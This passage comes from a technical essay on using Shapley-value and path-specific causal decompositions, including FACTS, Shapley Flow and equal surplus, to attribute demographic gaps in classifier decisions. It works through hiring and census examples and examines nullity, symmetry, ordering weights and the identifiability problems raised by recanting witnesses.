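The difference matters if we fill in missing features conditionally on the known ones, as Frye and colleagues suggest. One example is the screen that invites everyone with a degree. If the groups are of equal size, learning that an applicant has experience raises the chance that they have a degree from 60% to 85%, and learning that they have no experience lowers it to 48%. Experience therefore changes $v$ when it is the first feature we learn, although the screen never uses it. Its Shapley value is half the change, or 0.124 for people with experience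 and −0.061 for people without. The share with experience differs by 0.38 between the groups, so the method attributes 0.38 × 0.185 = 0.07 of the gap of 0.40 to an unused feature. An auditor might conclude that the employer uses experience when it does not.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) treats the two versions as separate axioms. Conditional Shapley values satisfy the axiom about $v$ but not the one about $f$, while ordinary Shapley values satisfy both. FACTS changes the classifier's inputs and observes the result, so it also gives zero to any path that ends in a feature the classifier doesn't use.

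A path's contribution can still depend on the graph. For the degree screen, both paths through experience are null if degrees lead to experience. In the second labour market, employers pay for degrees, so experience leads to degrees instead. The path group → experience → degree → prediction then contributes 0.09 of the 0.40 gap, although the classifier and the data are the same.

Whether a path is null can depend on whether we explain a score or a decision. Suppose an applicant scores 0.9 for a degree plus 0.05 for experience, and the cut-off is 0.5. Experience never changes the decision, so β is null for the decision. But by linearity, β contributes 0.05 × 0.28 = 0.014 to the gap in scores. An auditor who explained only the decisions would have to redo the analysis if the employer lowered the cut-off to 0.04.

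### A zero for a path that matters

The converse of nullity is false. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, each an exact copy of the protected attribute, and gives the favourable answer when they differ. Call the two paths σ and τ. The rate of favourable answers is

$$h = \sigma + \tau - 2\sigma\tau.$$

In practice the copies always agree, so nobody gets the favourable answer and the gap is zero. Switching on either path first raises the rate of favourable answers from 0 to 1, and switching on the other returns it to 0. Each path's contribution is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, although either one alone can reverse every decision. If an engineer concluded from the zero for σ that this input could be removed, and fixed it at 0, the classifier would accept everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0.

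Reporting the spread across orderings, as Daniel and colleagues recommend, exposes the problem if paths that are off carry the value for group 0, because the increases are then 1 and −1. With FACTS's random substitutes and groups of equal size, the spread can hide the problem too. Switching on σ first raises the average value from 0 to 0.5 in both groups, so the difference between them is zero at every step. The auditor has to look at the changes for individual people or use a fixed substitute value.

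*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the same problem occurs with features, where an input can be relevant to a prediction and still have a Shapley value of exactly zero. It also gives examples of irrelevant inputs with non-zero values. These examples don't contradict nullity, because an input can be irrelevant to one person's prediction and still change the average prediction when added to some set of other inputs.

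### Using feature values to test for parity

Lundberg's method tests for demographic parity by checking that each feature's Shapley values are alike in both groups. Ferrara objects that this check is neither sufficient nor necessary for parity, an objection that goes back to a lemma by Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) in *Beyond Demographic Parity*. Under their strict definition of parity, the whole distribution of scores must be the same in both groups, not just the average.

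To show that equal Shapley values do not guarantee equal scores, they use two fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and define the score as the first minus the second. Group 1 contains the cases where the coins match, and group 0 contains the cases where they differ. Each coin comes up 1 half the time in both groups, so each feature's Shapley values have the same distribution in both. But everyone in group 1 scores 0, while members of group 0 score 1 or −1.

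This counterexample is less damaging to a division of the gap than it looks, because the average score is zero in both groups, as efficiency requires. If we explain a yes-or-no decision directly, contributions that are all zero do imply parity, since the share of favourable answers determines the whole distribution. They don't guarantee parity if we explain a score and then apply a cut-off. In the coin example, a cut-off at 0.5 accepts half of group 0 and nobody in group 1.

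The other half of the lemma also applies to decisions. In Mougan and colleagues' example, one input averages −2 in group 1 and 2 in group 0, the other averages 2 in group 1 and −2 in group 0, and their sum has the same distribution in both groups. The model therefore satisfies parity, but the features' contributions to the gap in average scores are −4 and 4.

Looking only at the protected attribute's own Shapley value is worse, because that value is zero even for the original hiring screen, which does not use group membership as an input.

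Mougan and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call equal treatment. It requires a person's Shapley values, taken together, to be independent of their group. This implies parity, because the score is the sum of those values plus a constant. To test it, they train a second classifier to guess people's group from their Shapley values and check whether it does better than chance. By design, a model that reaches parity through opposing effects fails this test.

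### Dividing the gap without nullity

Efficiency and linearity alone do not protect unused paths. The equal surplus value, which Driessen and Funaki proposed in 1991, satisfies both, and symmetry as well. It gives each of $n$ players what they would earn alone, plus an equal share of whatever is left:

$$ES_i = v(\{i\}) + \frac{1}{n}\Big[v(N) - \sum_{j} v(\{j\})\Big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all players and $v(\emptyset) = 0$.

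The hiring example has four paths once we add the unused one through distance. If we start from group 0's invitation rate and switch on each path alone, the paths add 0.04, 0.16, 0 and 0. That leaves 0.20 of the gap, or 0.05 for each path when split equally. If we instead start from group 1's rate and switch off each path alone, the effects are 0.24, 0.32, 0.16 and 0. These exceed the gap by 0.32, so each path loses 0.08.

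| | α | β | γ | Unused path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Equal surplus, from group 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Equal surplus, from group 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

Under equal surplus, an unused path appears to widen or narrow the gap, depending on the starting point. The shares also depend on how many paths are listed. Starting from group 0, ten unused paths would together receive 0.15 of the 0.40, so an employer could reduce the blame assigned to the paths it does use by adding irrelevant questions to the form.

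Game theorists have studied such rules because nullity is a moral position when the players are people. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, observe that nullity would justify giving unemployed people no share of national income, which conflicts with the views of John Rawls and others who base claims on need or membership. They replace it with a weaker condition that applies when we add a second game in which some player contributes nothing. That player's share may change, but only by an amount that depends on the total value of the added game. Together with efficiency, linearity and symmetry, this condition permits any weighted combination of the Shapley value and an equal split, with weights that add up to 1. Weighting the two equally would give our unused path 0.05.

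Other replacements for nullity each lead to a single rule. *Null or Nullifying Players* (van den Brink, 2007) shows that we get the equal split if we require a zero for players whose presence reduces every team's value to zero, instead of for players who add nothing. *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players* (Casajus and Huettner, 2013) considers players who only prevent cooperation, so that any team with such a player earns the sum of what its members would earn alone. Requiring the rule to give these players their solo earnings leads to equal surplus division.

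The moral arguments don't apply to causal paths, which have no needs and no claim to a share. If an unused path receives 0.05, the employer may spend money changing something that doesn't affect who is invited.

### Five rules applied to census data

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues nevertheless use this wider family of rules to explain unfairness by feature. Their census model uses age, education, weekly hours and marital status to predict who earns more than $50,000. For men and women separately, they take the true positive rate, the share of high earners that the model identifies, and divide it by 0.5, the rate of a random classifier. The difference between men and women is 0.482 on this scale, or about 24 percentage points. The table shows how five rules split this difference.

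| Rule | Age | Education | Weekly hours | Marital status | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.430 | 0.067 | 0.281 | −0.296 | 0.482 |
| Equal surplus | 0.817 | −0.152 | 0.218 | −0.402 | 0.482 |
| Consensus | 0.624 | −0.043 | 0.250 | −0.349 | 0.482 |
| Least square prenucleolus | 0.409 | 0.076 | 0.288 | −0.292 | 0.482 |
| Solidarity | 0.131 | 0.042 | 0.087 | −0.019 | 0.241 |

The solidarity value has a smaller total because it also moves the two groups' shares closer together in the first stage of the method. Age, hours and marital status each keep the same sign under all five rules. But age receives almost twice as much under equal surplus as under Shapley, and education changes sign.

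One reason to use other rules is speed. Equal surplus needs only the values of each player alone, the full set and the empty set. For 32 paths, that is 34 evaluations instead of more than four billion. With four features, though, the exact Shapley value needs only 16. This study saved time by using a formula for the confidence intervals. With it, all five rules together took about 8 minutes on a 56-core machine, whereas resampling the data 1,000 times took 78 to 99 minutes per rule.

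The other reason is robustness. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues cite evidence that Shapley values can overstate irrelevant features, so they count a feature as a source of unfairness only if the difference is significant under at least three of the five rules. Age, hours and marital status meet this criterion. However, the five results are not independent, because the consensus value is the average of the Shapley and equal surplus values. Dropping nullity does not solve the problem of irrelevant features either, because equal surplus can assign part of the gap to a feature that the model never uses.

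Correcting the model for unequal error rates reduced the total difference to 0.047, which is not statistically significant. The Shapley values for age and hours were then between 0.00 and 0.03 in both groups, while equal surplus gave each feature about −0.10. The equal surplus amounts were almost the same for men and women, so they cancelled in the comparison, but an auditor who read them group by group could have thought that both features still mattered.

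### Small values for paths that are truly null

In real data, a null path often gets a small non-zero contribution. If the classifier doesn't use a feature, the path that ends there gets exactly zero, however badly the analyst has fitted the equations.[^3] But a trained model may give a useless feature a small weight. And if the link with no effect is between the group and a feature, the analyst has to estimate its strength from data, and the estimate may not be exactly zero.

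Suppose an employer invites everyone born in the first half of the year, which is half of each group. The path group → birth date → prediction is then null. But in a sample of 1,000 applicants per group, the shares invited from the two groups will differ by chance, with a standard error of 0.022. If the analyst includes an arrow from group to birth date, FACTS will attribute that difference to the path, and contributions of up to about 0.04 in either direction would be unsurprising. With 100,000 applicants per group, the range shrinks to about 0.004.

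A confidence interval helps judge such values, but it cannot show that a contribution is zero. In the census study, the 95% interval for education's Shapley difference of 0.067 runs from −0.035 to 0.169. The data are compatible with no contribution, but also with one of 0.15, almost a third of the total difference.

[^3]: This assumes the program uses the same substitute values before and after switching the path on. If it draws new ones each time, chance differences can produce a non-zero estimate even for an unused feature.

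## What the three properties leave open: symmetry, permitted orders and grouping

Efficiency, linearity and nullity exclude equal surplus and similar rules, but they allow infinitely many ways to divide the gap. FACTS gives every ordering of the paths the same weight. Other weights also satisfy the three properties and can lead an auditor to different conclusions about the same screen.

### Any fixed weighting will do

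Give each ordering $\pi$ a weight $w(\pi)$, with weights that add up to 1 and do not depend on the classifier. The proof that the weighted average satisfies all three properties takes three lines:

1. Efficiency: in every ordering the increases add up to $v(P) - v(\emptyset)$, so their weighted average does too.
2. Linearity: every increase is a difference between two values of $v$, so a fixed weighted sum of increases is linear in $v$.
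3. Nullity: a null path adds zero in every ordering, and any weighted average of zeros is zero.

α is the path through the degree alone, β the path through experience alone, and γ the path through both. In the hiring example, splitting the gap using any one of the six orderings satisfies the three properties, and weighted averages of these splits can give γ any contribution from 0 to 0.16.

Frye and colleagues make the same point about features. They note that the values obtained from any distribution over orderings satisfy all the usual conditions except symmetry, and call them asymmetric Shapley values. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), describes these values as the unique solution without symmetry, but this can only be true of the whole family.

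The weights can even be negative. If we give αβγ a weight of 2 and βγα a weight of −1, the contributions become −0.16, 0.24 and 0.32, which still add up to 0.40. But α now appears to narrow the gap, although switching it on never lowers the invitation rate. Allowing negative weights lets us get any three contributions that add up to 0.40.

Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, studied what each of Shapley's conditions contributes. He replaced symmetry with the condition that if adding a player never lowers the value of any team, no player may receive a negative share. The weights can then be read as probabilities, and the resulting rules are called random-order values. Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, notes that without such a condition some weights can be negative.

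Khmelnitskaya also shows that, with at least three players, we do not need to assume linearity. A rule is a random-order value, and therefore linear, if it is efficient, gives null players nothing, bases each player's share only on the amounts that player adds, and never lowers the share when those amounts rise. With two players, a rule can meet all these conditions without being linear, for example by always giving Ada the smaller of her two possible increases and Ben the larger of his.

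### How symmetry settles the answer

By linearity, we can treat each term in the formula for the invitation rates as a separate game. In the game 0.04α, the other two paths are null, so α receives the whole 0.04. In the same way, β receives 0.16. In the game $0.12\alpha\beta\gamma$, which is worth 0.12 only when all three paths are on, efficiency requires the shares to add up to 0.12 but does not determine how large each one is.

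Symmetry requires the paths in an interaction term to receive equal shares, as they do in FACTS, because the paths are interchangeable within that term's game. Every value function is a sum of such terms, so the four properties together determine exactly one attribution.

According to Sobolev, Shapley's 1953 paper *A value for n-person games* required symmetry, meaning that renaming the players should only rename their shares. Pan and colleagues do not list this property, but FACTS has it because swapping two interchangeable paths turns any ordering into another with the same weight. An auditor asked why α gets 0.12 and not 0.04 has to appeal to symmetry, because the three listed properties allow both values.

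These conditions compare many games, while the auditor has only one classifier. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that we need only consider the subgames of the game in question and the games we get by adding and subtracting them. In a subgame, some players are permanently absent, so for the hiring screen we compare versions of the same calculation in which some paths always stay off.

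Weakening symmetry, rather than dropping it, may also leave more than one possible value. *Graph Value for Cooperative Games* considers teams that grow along the connections of a network, such as groups of friends who bring in their own friends. Its weaker symmetry condition allows a range of values. Choosing one usually means specifying a random ordering, which the paper interprets as an agreement among the players about how teams are likely to form.

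### Do paths deserve equal treatment?

Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry can hide known causal relationships. If one feature determines another, the two carry the same information, and symmetry can divide the credit between a cause and its effect. Their remedy is to put known causes before their effects, which does not require a complete causal graph. If only one cause is known, we can put that feature first and weight all orderings of the others equally.

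Wang and colleagues reply that this hides direct effects instead. In their example, the season influences rain and sprinkler use, which determine whether the pavement is wet, and a model predicts whether it is slippery. Putting the season first gives it all the credit, although drying the pavement would change the prediction. They also explain a survival prediction for one person in a US health survey, whose serum protein level gets −0.09 from ordinary Shapley values but 0.00 from asymmetric ones, because a variable placed before it in the graph receives the credit.

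Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, put the causal knowledge into the value function. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package that offers both methods, explains that the user must supply at least a partial causal order for either one. For causal Shapley values, the user must also state which groups of features share unrecorded causes. Wang and colleagues object that this method still makes a feature share its credit with the causes that come before it.

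The case for asymmetry is weaker when the players are paths. FACTS already separates direct from indirect effects, and its value function includes the causal graph's arrows, so the choice of orderings only decides which paths receive the interactions. The graph does not determine which orderings to use. People usually finish their degrees before they look for work, so an analyst might switch on α and γ before β. If paths that are off carry the value for group 0, the contributions of α, β and γ are then 0.06, 0.32 and 0.02, and β accounts for 80% of the gap.

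Past employers could object that their preference for group 1 would have had much less effect if degrees had been equally common. Switching on β first gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.08, which halves their share to 40%. Both calculations correctly describe the same labour market. Frye and colleagues likewise allow either choice for features, since one may prefer to explain a result by its root causes or by its immediate ones. Weighting the orders equally at least prevents an interested party from choosing the order that suits it.

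Equal treatment sometimes looks wrong. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Ordinary Shapley values tend to split responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit, although the bank never checked her credit. The bank's decisions would be identical if it checked credit first and gender second, so a method based only on decisions cannot distinguish the two procedures.

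The paper's own score ranks gender above credit by holding fixed the fact that nobody checked Alice's credit. This uses knowledge of the bank's procedure that an auditor may not have. The analyst must still choose how much weight to give each circumstance that could be held fixed, and the score depends on that choice.

### Shapley Flow and its four permitted orders

Shapley Flow, Wang and colleagues' method for crediting arrows, restricts the orderings differently. It treats each arrow as a channel for messages. Until a message has passed, the variable at the arrow's end uses an old "background" value of the variable at its start. In the hiring example, the background can be the same applicant in group 0, and we then send the messages that change the applicant's group to 1.

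The messages travel depth first:

1. Choose one of the arrows that leave the group and send the message along it.
2. From the variable it reaches, follow every onward route to the prediction, one after another.
3. Each time the prediction changes, credit the change to every arrow on the route just completed.
4. Only then return to the group and start on its next arrow.

A path's credit is its average contribution over all such orders, and an arrow's credit is the sum of the credits of the paths that contain it. In the hiring example, α and γ both start with the arrow from group to degree, so β cannot come between them. This rules out αβγ and γβα and leaves the four orders αγβ, γαβ, βαγ and βγα. The table compares the average over these four orders with the alternatives discussed above. Paths that are off carry the value for group 0.

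| Orderings averaged | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six (FACTS) | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Depth-first orders (Shapley Flow) | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| α and γ before β | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| β before α and γ | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Shapley Flow is close to FACTS here. Half of its orders are those in the third row and the other half are those in the fourth, so education comes first as often as employers do.

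The proportion of permitted orders falls quickly as graphs get larger. Daniel and colleagues' example of drinking and blood pressure has four paths, and 12 of its 24 orders are depth first. With three fully connected mediators, only 576 of the 40,320 orders are depth first.

The restriction comes from a condition called boundary consistency. A boundary divides the graph into a part whose arrows we follow and a part we treat as a black box. An arrow that crosses two different boundaries must receive the same credit at both. Otherwise, describing the black box in more detail could change the credit for arrows that lead into it.

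Equal weights on all six orderings violate this condition. Suppose an auditor treats everything after the group's two outgoing arrows as a black box. Opening the arrow to degree first raises the invitation rate from 0.08 to 0.16, and opening it second raises the rate from 0.24 to 0.48. The average increase is 0.16, which leaves 0.24 for the arrow to experience. A second auditor looks inside the box, finds three paths and uses FACTS, which gives the two paths through the arrow to degree a total of 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18. Shapley Flow gives them 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16, which matches the first auditor's result.

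Wang and colleagues prove the general point with an artificial game in which an arrow gets credit only when its message comes between two branches of another arrow. The arrow's credit is positive in the detailed view, but it is zero in the coarser view because the two branches are a single step and nothing can come between them.

"Shapley Flow: A Graph-based Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" proves that Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies boundary consistency together with efficiency, linearity and nullity at every boundary. Symmetry is not on this list, but the paper acknowledges that it is built into the use of ordered histories. It enters through the paper's version of efficiency. When a game's final value depends on the order of the messages, the total to be shared is defined as the average over all permitted orders, with equal weight on each.

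For an actual classifier, every order ends with the same prediction, and this version reduces to ordinary efficiency. If we required only that, other weightings of the four orders would also qualify. For example, putting all the weight on βαγ assigns 0.24 to the arrow to degree and 0.16 to the arrow to experience, whether or not we look inside the box. Boundary consistency therefore limits which orders are allowed, but we still need a reason to weight them equally.

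None of this matters for a model without interactions, where every ordering gives the same contributions. Wang and colleagues used linear models to check Shapley Flow against known effects, and a single ordering recovered the direct and indirect effects without error. In the health survey, asymmetric Shapley values had an average error of 1.5 for direct effects and 0.6 for indirect ones. This comparison favours Shapley Flow because asymmetric Shapley values give only one figure per feature, which cannot match two different targets.

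Shapley Flow also needs a complete causal graph, and Wang and colleagues leave graphs with arrows of unknown direction to future work. FACTS accepts such graphs and includes paths with an arrow into the group. An auditor with a fully directed graph and no arrows into the group could keep the FACTS value function and average it over the depth-first orders only.

### Unequal weights bring the group sizes back

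Another advantage of equal weights in FACTS is that they keep the contributions independent of the relative sizes of the groups. If an ordering and its reverse have different weights, the group sizes usually matter. Suppose an analyst allows only the two orderings that put α and γ before β. If group 1 makes up 10% of applicants, each contribution is 90% of the figure for these orderings plus 10% of the figure for their reverses, which put β first.

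| Group 1's share of applicants | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The screen, the structural equations and the gap are the same in every row, yet β's share of the gap falls from 76% to 44% as group 1 grows. An auditor comparing two employers could mistake this for a real difference in how past jobs affect the employers' decisions.

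When the groups are the same size, the analyst's choice of causal order has no effect, so putting β first would give the same middle row. An analyst who wants the order to matter should fix the substitute at one group's value and justify the choice of group. Shapley Flow's orders avoid the problem because the reverse of a depth-first order is also depth first.

### Grouping paths changes their shares

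Symmetry treats the listed players equally, so the split also depends on what we count as a player. In the hiring example, summing the FACTS contributions by final feature gave 0.12 for degree and 0.28 for experience.

We could instead make the two features the players from the start, so that β and γ always switch on together. If degree comes first, the invitation rate rises from 0.08 to 0.12 and then to 0.48. If experience comes first, it rises to 0.24 and then to 0.48. Degree adds 0.04 or 0.24, an average of 0.14, and experience adds 0.36 or 0.16, an average of 0.26.

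The difference of 0.02 comes entirely from the three-way interaction of 0.12. With paths as players, each path gets a third of it, so experience gets two thirds through its two paths. With features as players, each feature gets half. Both calculations use the same structural equations and split the same 0.40 total, and both satisfy symmetry for their own list of players.

The Owen value is a rule from game theory for players who belong to groups. It averages only over orderings that keep each group's members together. Wang and colleagues show that Shapley Flow gives this value to the last arrows of a tree-shaped graph. In the hiring example, Shapley Flow groups the two paths that start with the arrow to degree. Grouping the two paths that end in experience instead gives contributions of 0.14 for α, 0.21 for β and 0.05 for γ, which matches the calculation with features as players.

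When we add up paths by their last feature, Shapley Flow gives 0.11 to degree and 0.29 to experience, which does not match that calculation because its orders can separate β from γ. Only αγβ and βγα keep both pairs together. Averaging over these two orders gives 0.14, 0.24 and 0.02, which agrees with both ways of grouping the paths but reduces γ to a third of its FACTS contribution. In a larger graph, there may be no order that keeps every such group together.

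FACTS changes the list of players when it merges variables whose order it cannot determine. This can change the values assigned to paths that do not pass through the merged variables. Suppose a screen requires a degree, experience and a reference, and everyone in group 1 has all three while nobody in group 0 has any. The gap is 1, and it appears only when all three qualifications change together. With one path through each qualification, each path receives 1/3.

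If the analyst adds an undirected edge between experience and reference, FACTS merges the two into one variable, which leaves only two paths. The degree path's contribution then rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although neither the applicants nor the screen has changed. If the employer instead dropped the reference and recorded experience as four separate requirements, the degree path's contribution would fall to 1/5.

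When several variables measure the same thing, merging them can make the division more sensible. But Pan and colleagues' algorithm merges variables because their order is unclear, not because they measure the same thing. Two auditors who use different graphs should therefore check which variables each of them merged before they compare a path's contribution, even if the path appears in both lists.

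## When data cannot determine the path contributions

Two auditors can agree on the graph, the list of paths and the weights of the orderings, and still get different path contributions from the same records. This can happen because some of the invitation rates used to calculate the contributions depend on how the same applicant would have turned out in both groups, and the records show each applicant in only one.

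### The recanting witness

As before, α is the path through the degree alone, β the path through experience alone, and γ the path through both. When α is on and γ is off, FACTS applies the screen using the degree status each applicant would have in group 1, but determines their experience using the degree status they would have in group 0. The invitation rate then depends on how many applicants would have a degree in both groups and how many in only one. In the records, 40% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 have degrees, but we can't tell which graduates in group 1 would also have graduated in group 0.

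An experiment would not help, because even if we could assign people to groups at random, each person would still be in only one group, and we would see the same 40% and 80%.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the general rule. If a path that is on runs through a variable that has another route to the outcome that is off, even the results of every possible experiment cannot determine the effect. The paper calls such a variable a recanting witness because it behaves as if the cause had one value along the first route and another value along the second. If there is no recanting witness, and no unrecorded factor influences two of the variables, experiments determine the effect.

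The AIDS drug AZT, for example, can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics taken for it. If we ask how AZT would affect survival with the antibiotics route switched off, pneumonia is a recanting witness and the data cannot determine the answer. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so we can switch off that whole route at its start, and the data can determine how AZT would affect survival without it.

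The proof compares two invented models. In both, a variable $R$ equals 1 for two thirds of people without treatment and for one third with it. The treatment changes $R$ for everyone in the first model and for only a third of people in the second, but no experiment can distinguish the two. Avin and colleagues then add a variable that copies $R$, and an outcome that is 1 if $R$, the copy or a fair coin is 1. If $R$ takes the value it would have under one treatment condition and the copy takes the value it would have under the other, the outcome is never 0 in the first model but is 0 with probability 1/6 in the second.

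In the hiring example, the degree is a recanting witness whenever exactly one of α and γ is on, which happens in four of the eight combinations of switches. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) applies the same condition to training predictors in which chosen "unfair" paths have no effect. A regulator could therefore forbid any effect along β, or along α and γ together. Nobody could check from data whether a predictor obeyed a rule that forbade γ but allowed α.

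### How much the overlap matters

Let $j$ be the share of people who would have a degree in either group. It cannot exceed 0.4, the share of graduates in group 0. It cannot be below 0.2 either, because 0.4 and 0.8 add up to 1.2, so at least a fifth of people must be in both sets. The four undetermined invitation rates are:

| Paths switched on | Invitation rate |
|---|---|
| α | 0.08 + 0.1$j$ |
| γ | 0.04 + 0.1$j$ |
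| α and β | 0.16 + 0.4$j$ |
| β and γ | 0.08 + 0.4$j$ |

Averaging over the six orderings gives contributions of $0.14 - 0.05j$ for α, $0.18 + 0.10j$ for β and $0.08 - 0.05j$ for γ.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $j = 0.4$ | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| $j = 0.3$ | 0.125 | 0.21 | 0.065 |
| $j = 0.2$ | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

All our earlier results used $j = 0.4$, which means nobody would lose a degree by belonging to group 1. At $j = 0.2$, a fifth of people would have a degree only if they belonged to group 0. Efficiency, linearity and nullity hold for every value of $j$, so they cannot help us choose one.

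The uncertainty does not change the ranking of the paths here, and an auditor could report the ranges. A path's contribution at a single step varies more than its average. When γ is switched on immediately after β, it adds nothing to the invitation rate if $j = 0.4$ but lowers it by 0.08 if $j = 0.2$. When γ is switched on last, it adds 0.16 if $j = 0.4$ and 0.24 if $j = 0.2$, so part of the difference cancels in the average.

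The effect of $j$ is small because of how degrees and experience are related. A degree raises the chance of experience by 0.4 in group 1 and by 0.1 in group 0, and the 0.05 in the formula for α is one sixth of the difference between these increases. If the increase were the same in both groups, $j$ would drop out of all three contributions. Avin and colleagues mention a related exception for linear models, where data can determine path effects despite a recanting witness because only the average of each version matters, not how the two versions pair up within one person.

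In other labour markets, we cannot even determine from data which paths are null. Suppose half of each group has a degree, and the only people with experience are the graduates in group 1. The gap is 0.5. If group membership never affects who gets a degree, α and γ are null paths and β receives the whole 0.5. But the same frequencies would arise if changing anyone's group would change whether they have a degree. In that case β receives 0.33, and α and γ receive 0.08 each. Pan and colleagues exclude this second case by assuming that opposing influences never cancel exactly, which rules out an arrow from group to degree when the degree rates are equal.

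### Many noise terms fit the same data

FACTS produces a single answer because it holds each person's noise terms fixed. Pan and colleagues cite Hyvarinen and Pajunen's *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) for the proof that suitable noise terms exist. Hyvarinen and Pajunen also show that there is always "an infinity of solutions" when the form of the functions is unrestricted.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the general model "seriously unidentifiable". As we have already seen, suitable equations exist for either direction of the arrow between degree and experience, which is one consequence. The noise can also be ambiguous even when we know the direction of every arrow.

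Two solutions for the degree illustrate this, both using the noise term $U_D$ from our original equations. In both, members of group 0 have a degree if $U_D$ is below 0.4. Members of group 1 have a degree if $U_D$ is below 0.8 in the first solution, and if $U_D$ is above 0.2 in the second. Both solutions reproduce the degree rates and satisfy the independence assumption, but $j$ is 0.4 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

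An analyst who fits a probability and compares it with one random number per person gets the first solution without choosing it. Matching people by their rank within each group also assumes one solution without a deliberate choice, since matching the top tenth of one group to the bottom tenth of the other would fit the data equally well.

The usual choice is reasonable if whatever helps people to graduate in one group also helps them in the other. A scholarship reserved for group 0 would break this assumption, because some of its holders might not have graduated as members of group 1. An auditor can investigate whether such scholarships exist by studying the labour market, but not by checking how well the equations fit the data.

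### Avoiding the missing information

The simplest remedy is to treat α and γ as one path through the degree, so that we never need two versions of the degree for the same person. The combined path gets 0.16 and β gets 0.24 for every $j$, the same figures as for the two arrows that leave the group. We can still tell from them whether access to degrees or the preferences of past employers matter more, but we can no longer separate the value of the degree itself from the experience it brings.

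Daniel and colleagues offer the same remedy in their study of drinking and blood pressure, where body mass index is the recanting witness. Data determine only eight of the 32 effects they define for the four paths. If we combine the two paths that run through body mass index, data determine all the remaining effects.

We can also keep three paths and change the orderings. With Shapley Flow's depth-first orders, the contributions stay at 0.11, 0.24 and 0.05 whatever the value of $j$. Because these orders keep α and γ together, the increases for β need only one version of the degree. The increases for α depend on $j$, but the $j$ terms cancel. α adds $0.1j$ when it comes first and $0.12 - 0.1j$ when it comes straight after γ, and the terms cancel in the same way in the two orders that start with β. This is a practical but limited argument for Shapley Flow's orders, because the cancellation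 relies on the degree having only two values and can fail for a variable such as years of schooling.

Daniel and colleagues also show how to keep the four separate paths and test how much the missing information matters. They repeat the analysis with correlations from 0 to 1 between a man's body mass index as a heavy drinker and his body mass index otherwise, and the results hardly change. A negative correlation is unlikely for body weight, but an auditor should be careful about ruling it out for other variables. In the hiring example, ruling it out would mean that $j$ is at least 0.32, which removes more than half of the range the data allow.

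Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, change the definition of a path effect instead. They give the variables on the chosen path fresh noise, as if the screen used a randomly chosen person's degree. Data then determine the effect even with a recanting witness, but the calculation no longer describes a single applicant. Sending the value for group 1 along α should change nothing for people already in group 1, but under this definition their invitation rate falls from 0.48 to 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.416, because the degree and the experience now come from different people. Path contributions based on such values need not add up to the actual gap.

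Other researchers choose an effect they can estimate from data. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) study pulse oximeters, which tend to overestimate blood oxygen in dark-skinned patients and could delay their treatment. They estimate how race affects the use of invasive ventilation through oxygen readings, while other measurements stay as they are. This is possible only under certain causal relations between the oxygen readings and the other measurements. For instance, if the readings also influenced the other measurements, they would be a recanting witness. In two large sets of intensive care records, the path through oxygen readings had little effect on how many patients received ventilation. It had more effect on how long ventilation lasted, though the size of that effect differed between the two sets.

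### How many individuals a path harms

A path can also help some people and harm others, which an average does not show. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) define harm as the share of individuals whom a treatment leaves worse off. They split it into direct harm and indirect harm, which occurs through a mediator such as a drug's side effects. Their work concerns treatments, not fairness, but an auditor could similarly ask what share of individuals group membership leaves worse off, directly or through a mediator.

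The direct and indirect harms do not add up to the total harm. In one example, the direct path harms half of the population and benefits the other half, and the indirect path has an equal and opposite effect on each person. Each path therefore harms half of the population, although nobody is worse off overall.

Data cannot determine these shares, even in a randomised trial, because we never see the same person with and without the treatment. Yan and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest and largest shares that fit the data. For example, if 30% would have a poor outcome with the treatment and 10% without it, the treatment must harm at least 20% of people. The bounds tighten if we calculate them separately for people with similar recorded characteristics and average the results.

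In the hiring example, 8% of applicants would be invited if everyone belonged to group 0, and 48% if everyone belonged to group 1. The share who would be invited in group 0 but rejected in group 1 could be anything from zero to 8%. Our equations assume this share is zero, because in them belonging to group 1 never removes a person's degree or experience. An employer therefore could not use a FACTS result based on these equations as proof that no applicant is worse off in group 1.

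### Unrecorded common causes

So far, we have assumed that no unrecorded factor influences both degree and experience. Suppose unrecorded family wealth helps people get a degree and experience, and is equally common in the two groups. The noise terms are then still independent of the group, but not of each other.

In the extreme case, a degree does not affect anyone's chances of finding work, so path γ does not exist, and graduates have experience more often only because their families are richer. We can construct such a labour market with exactly the same frequencies as the original, while still assuming that nobody loses a degree by belonging to group 1. The contribution of α could then be anything from 0.04 to 0.23, and that of β anything from 0.17 to 0.36.

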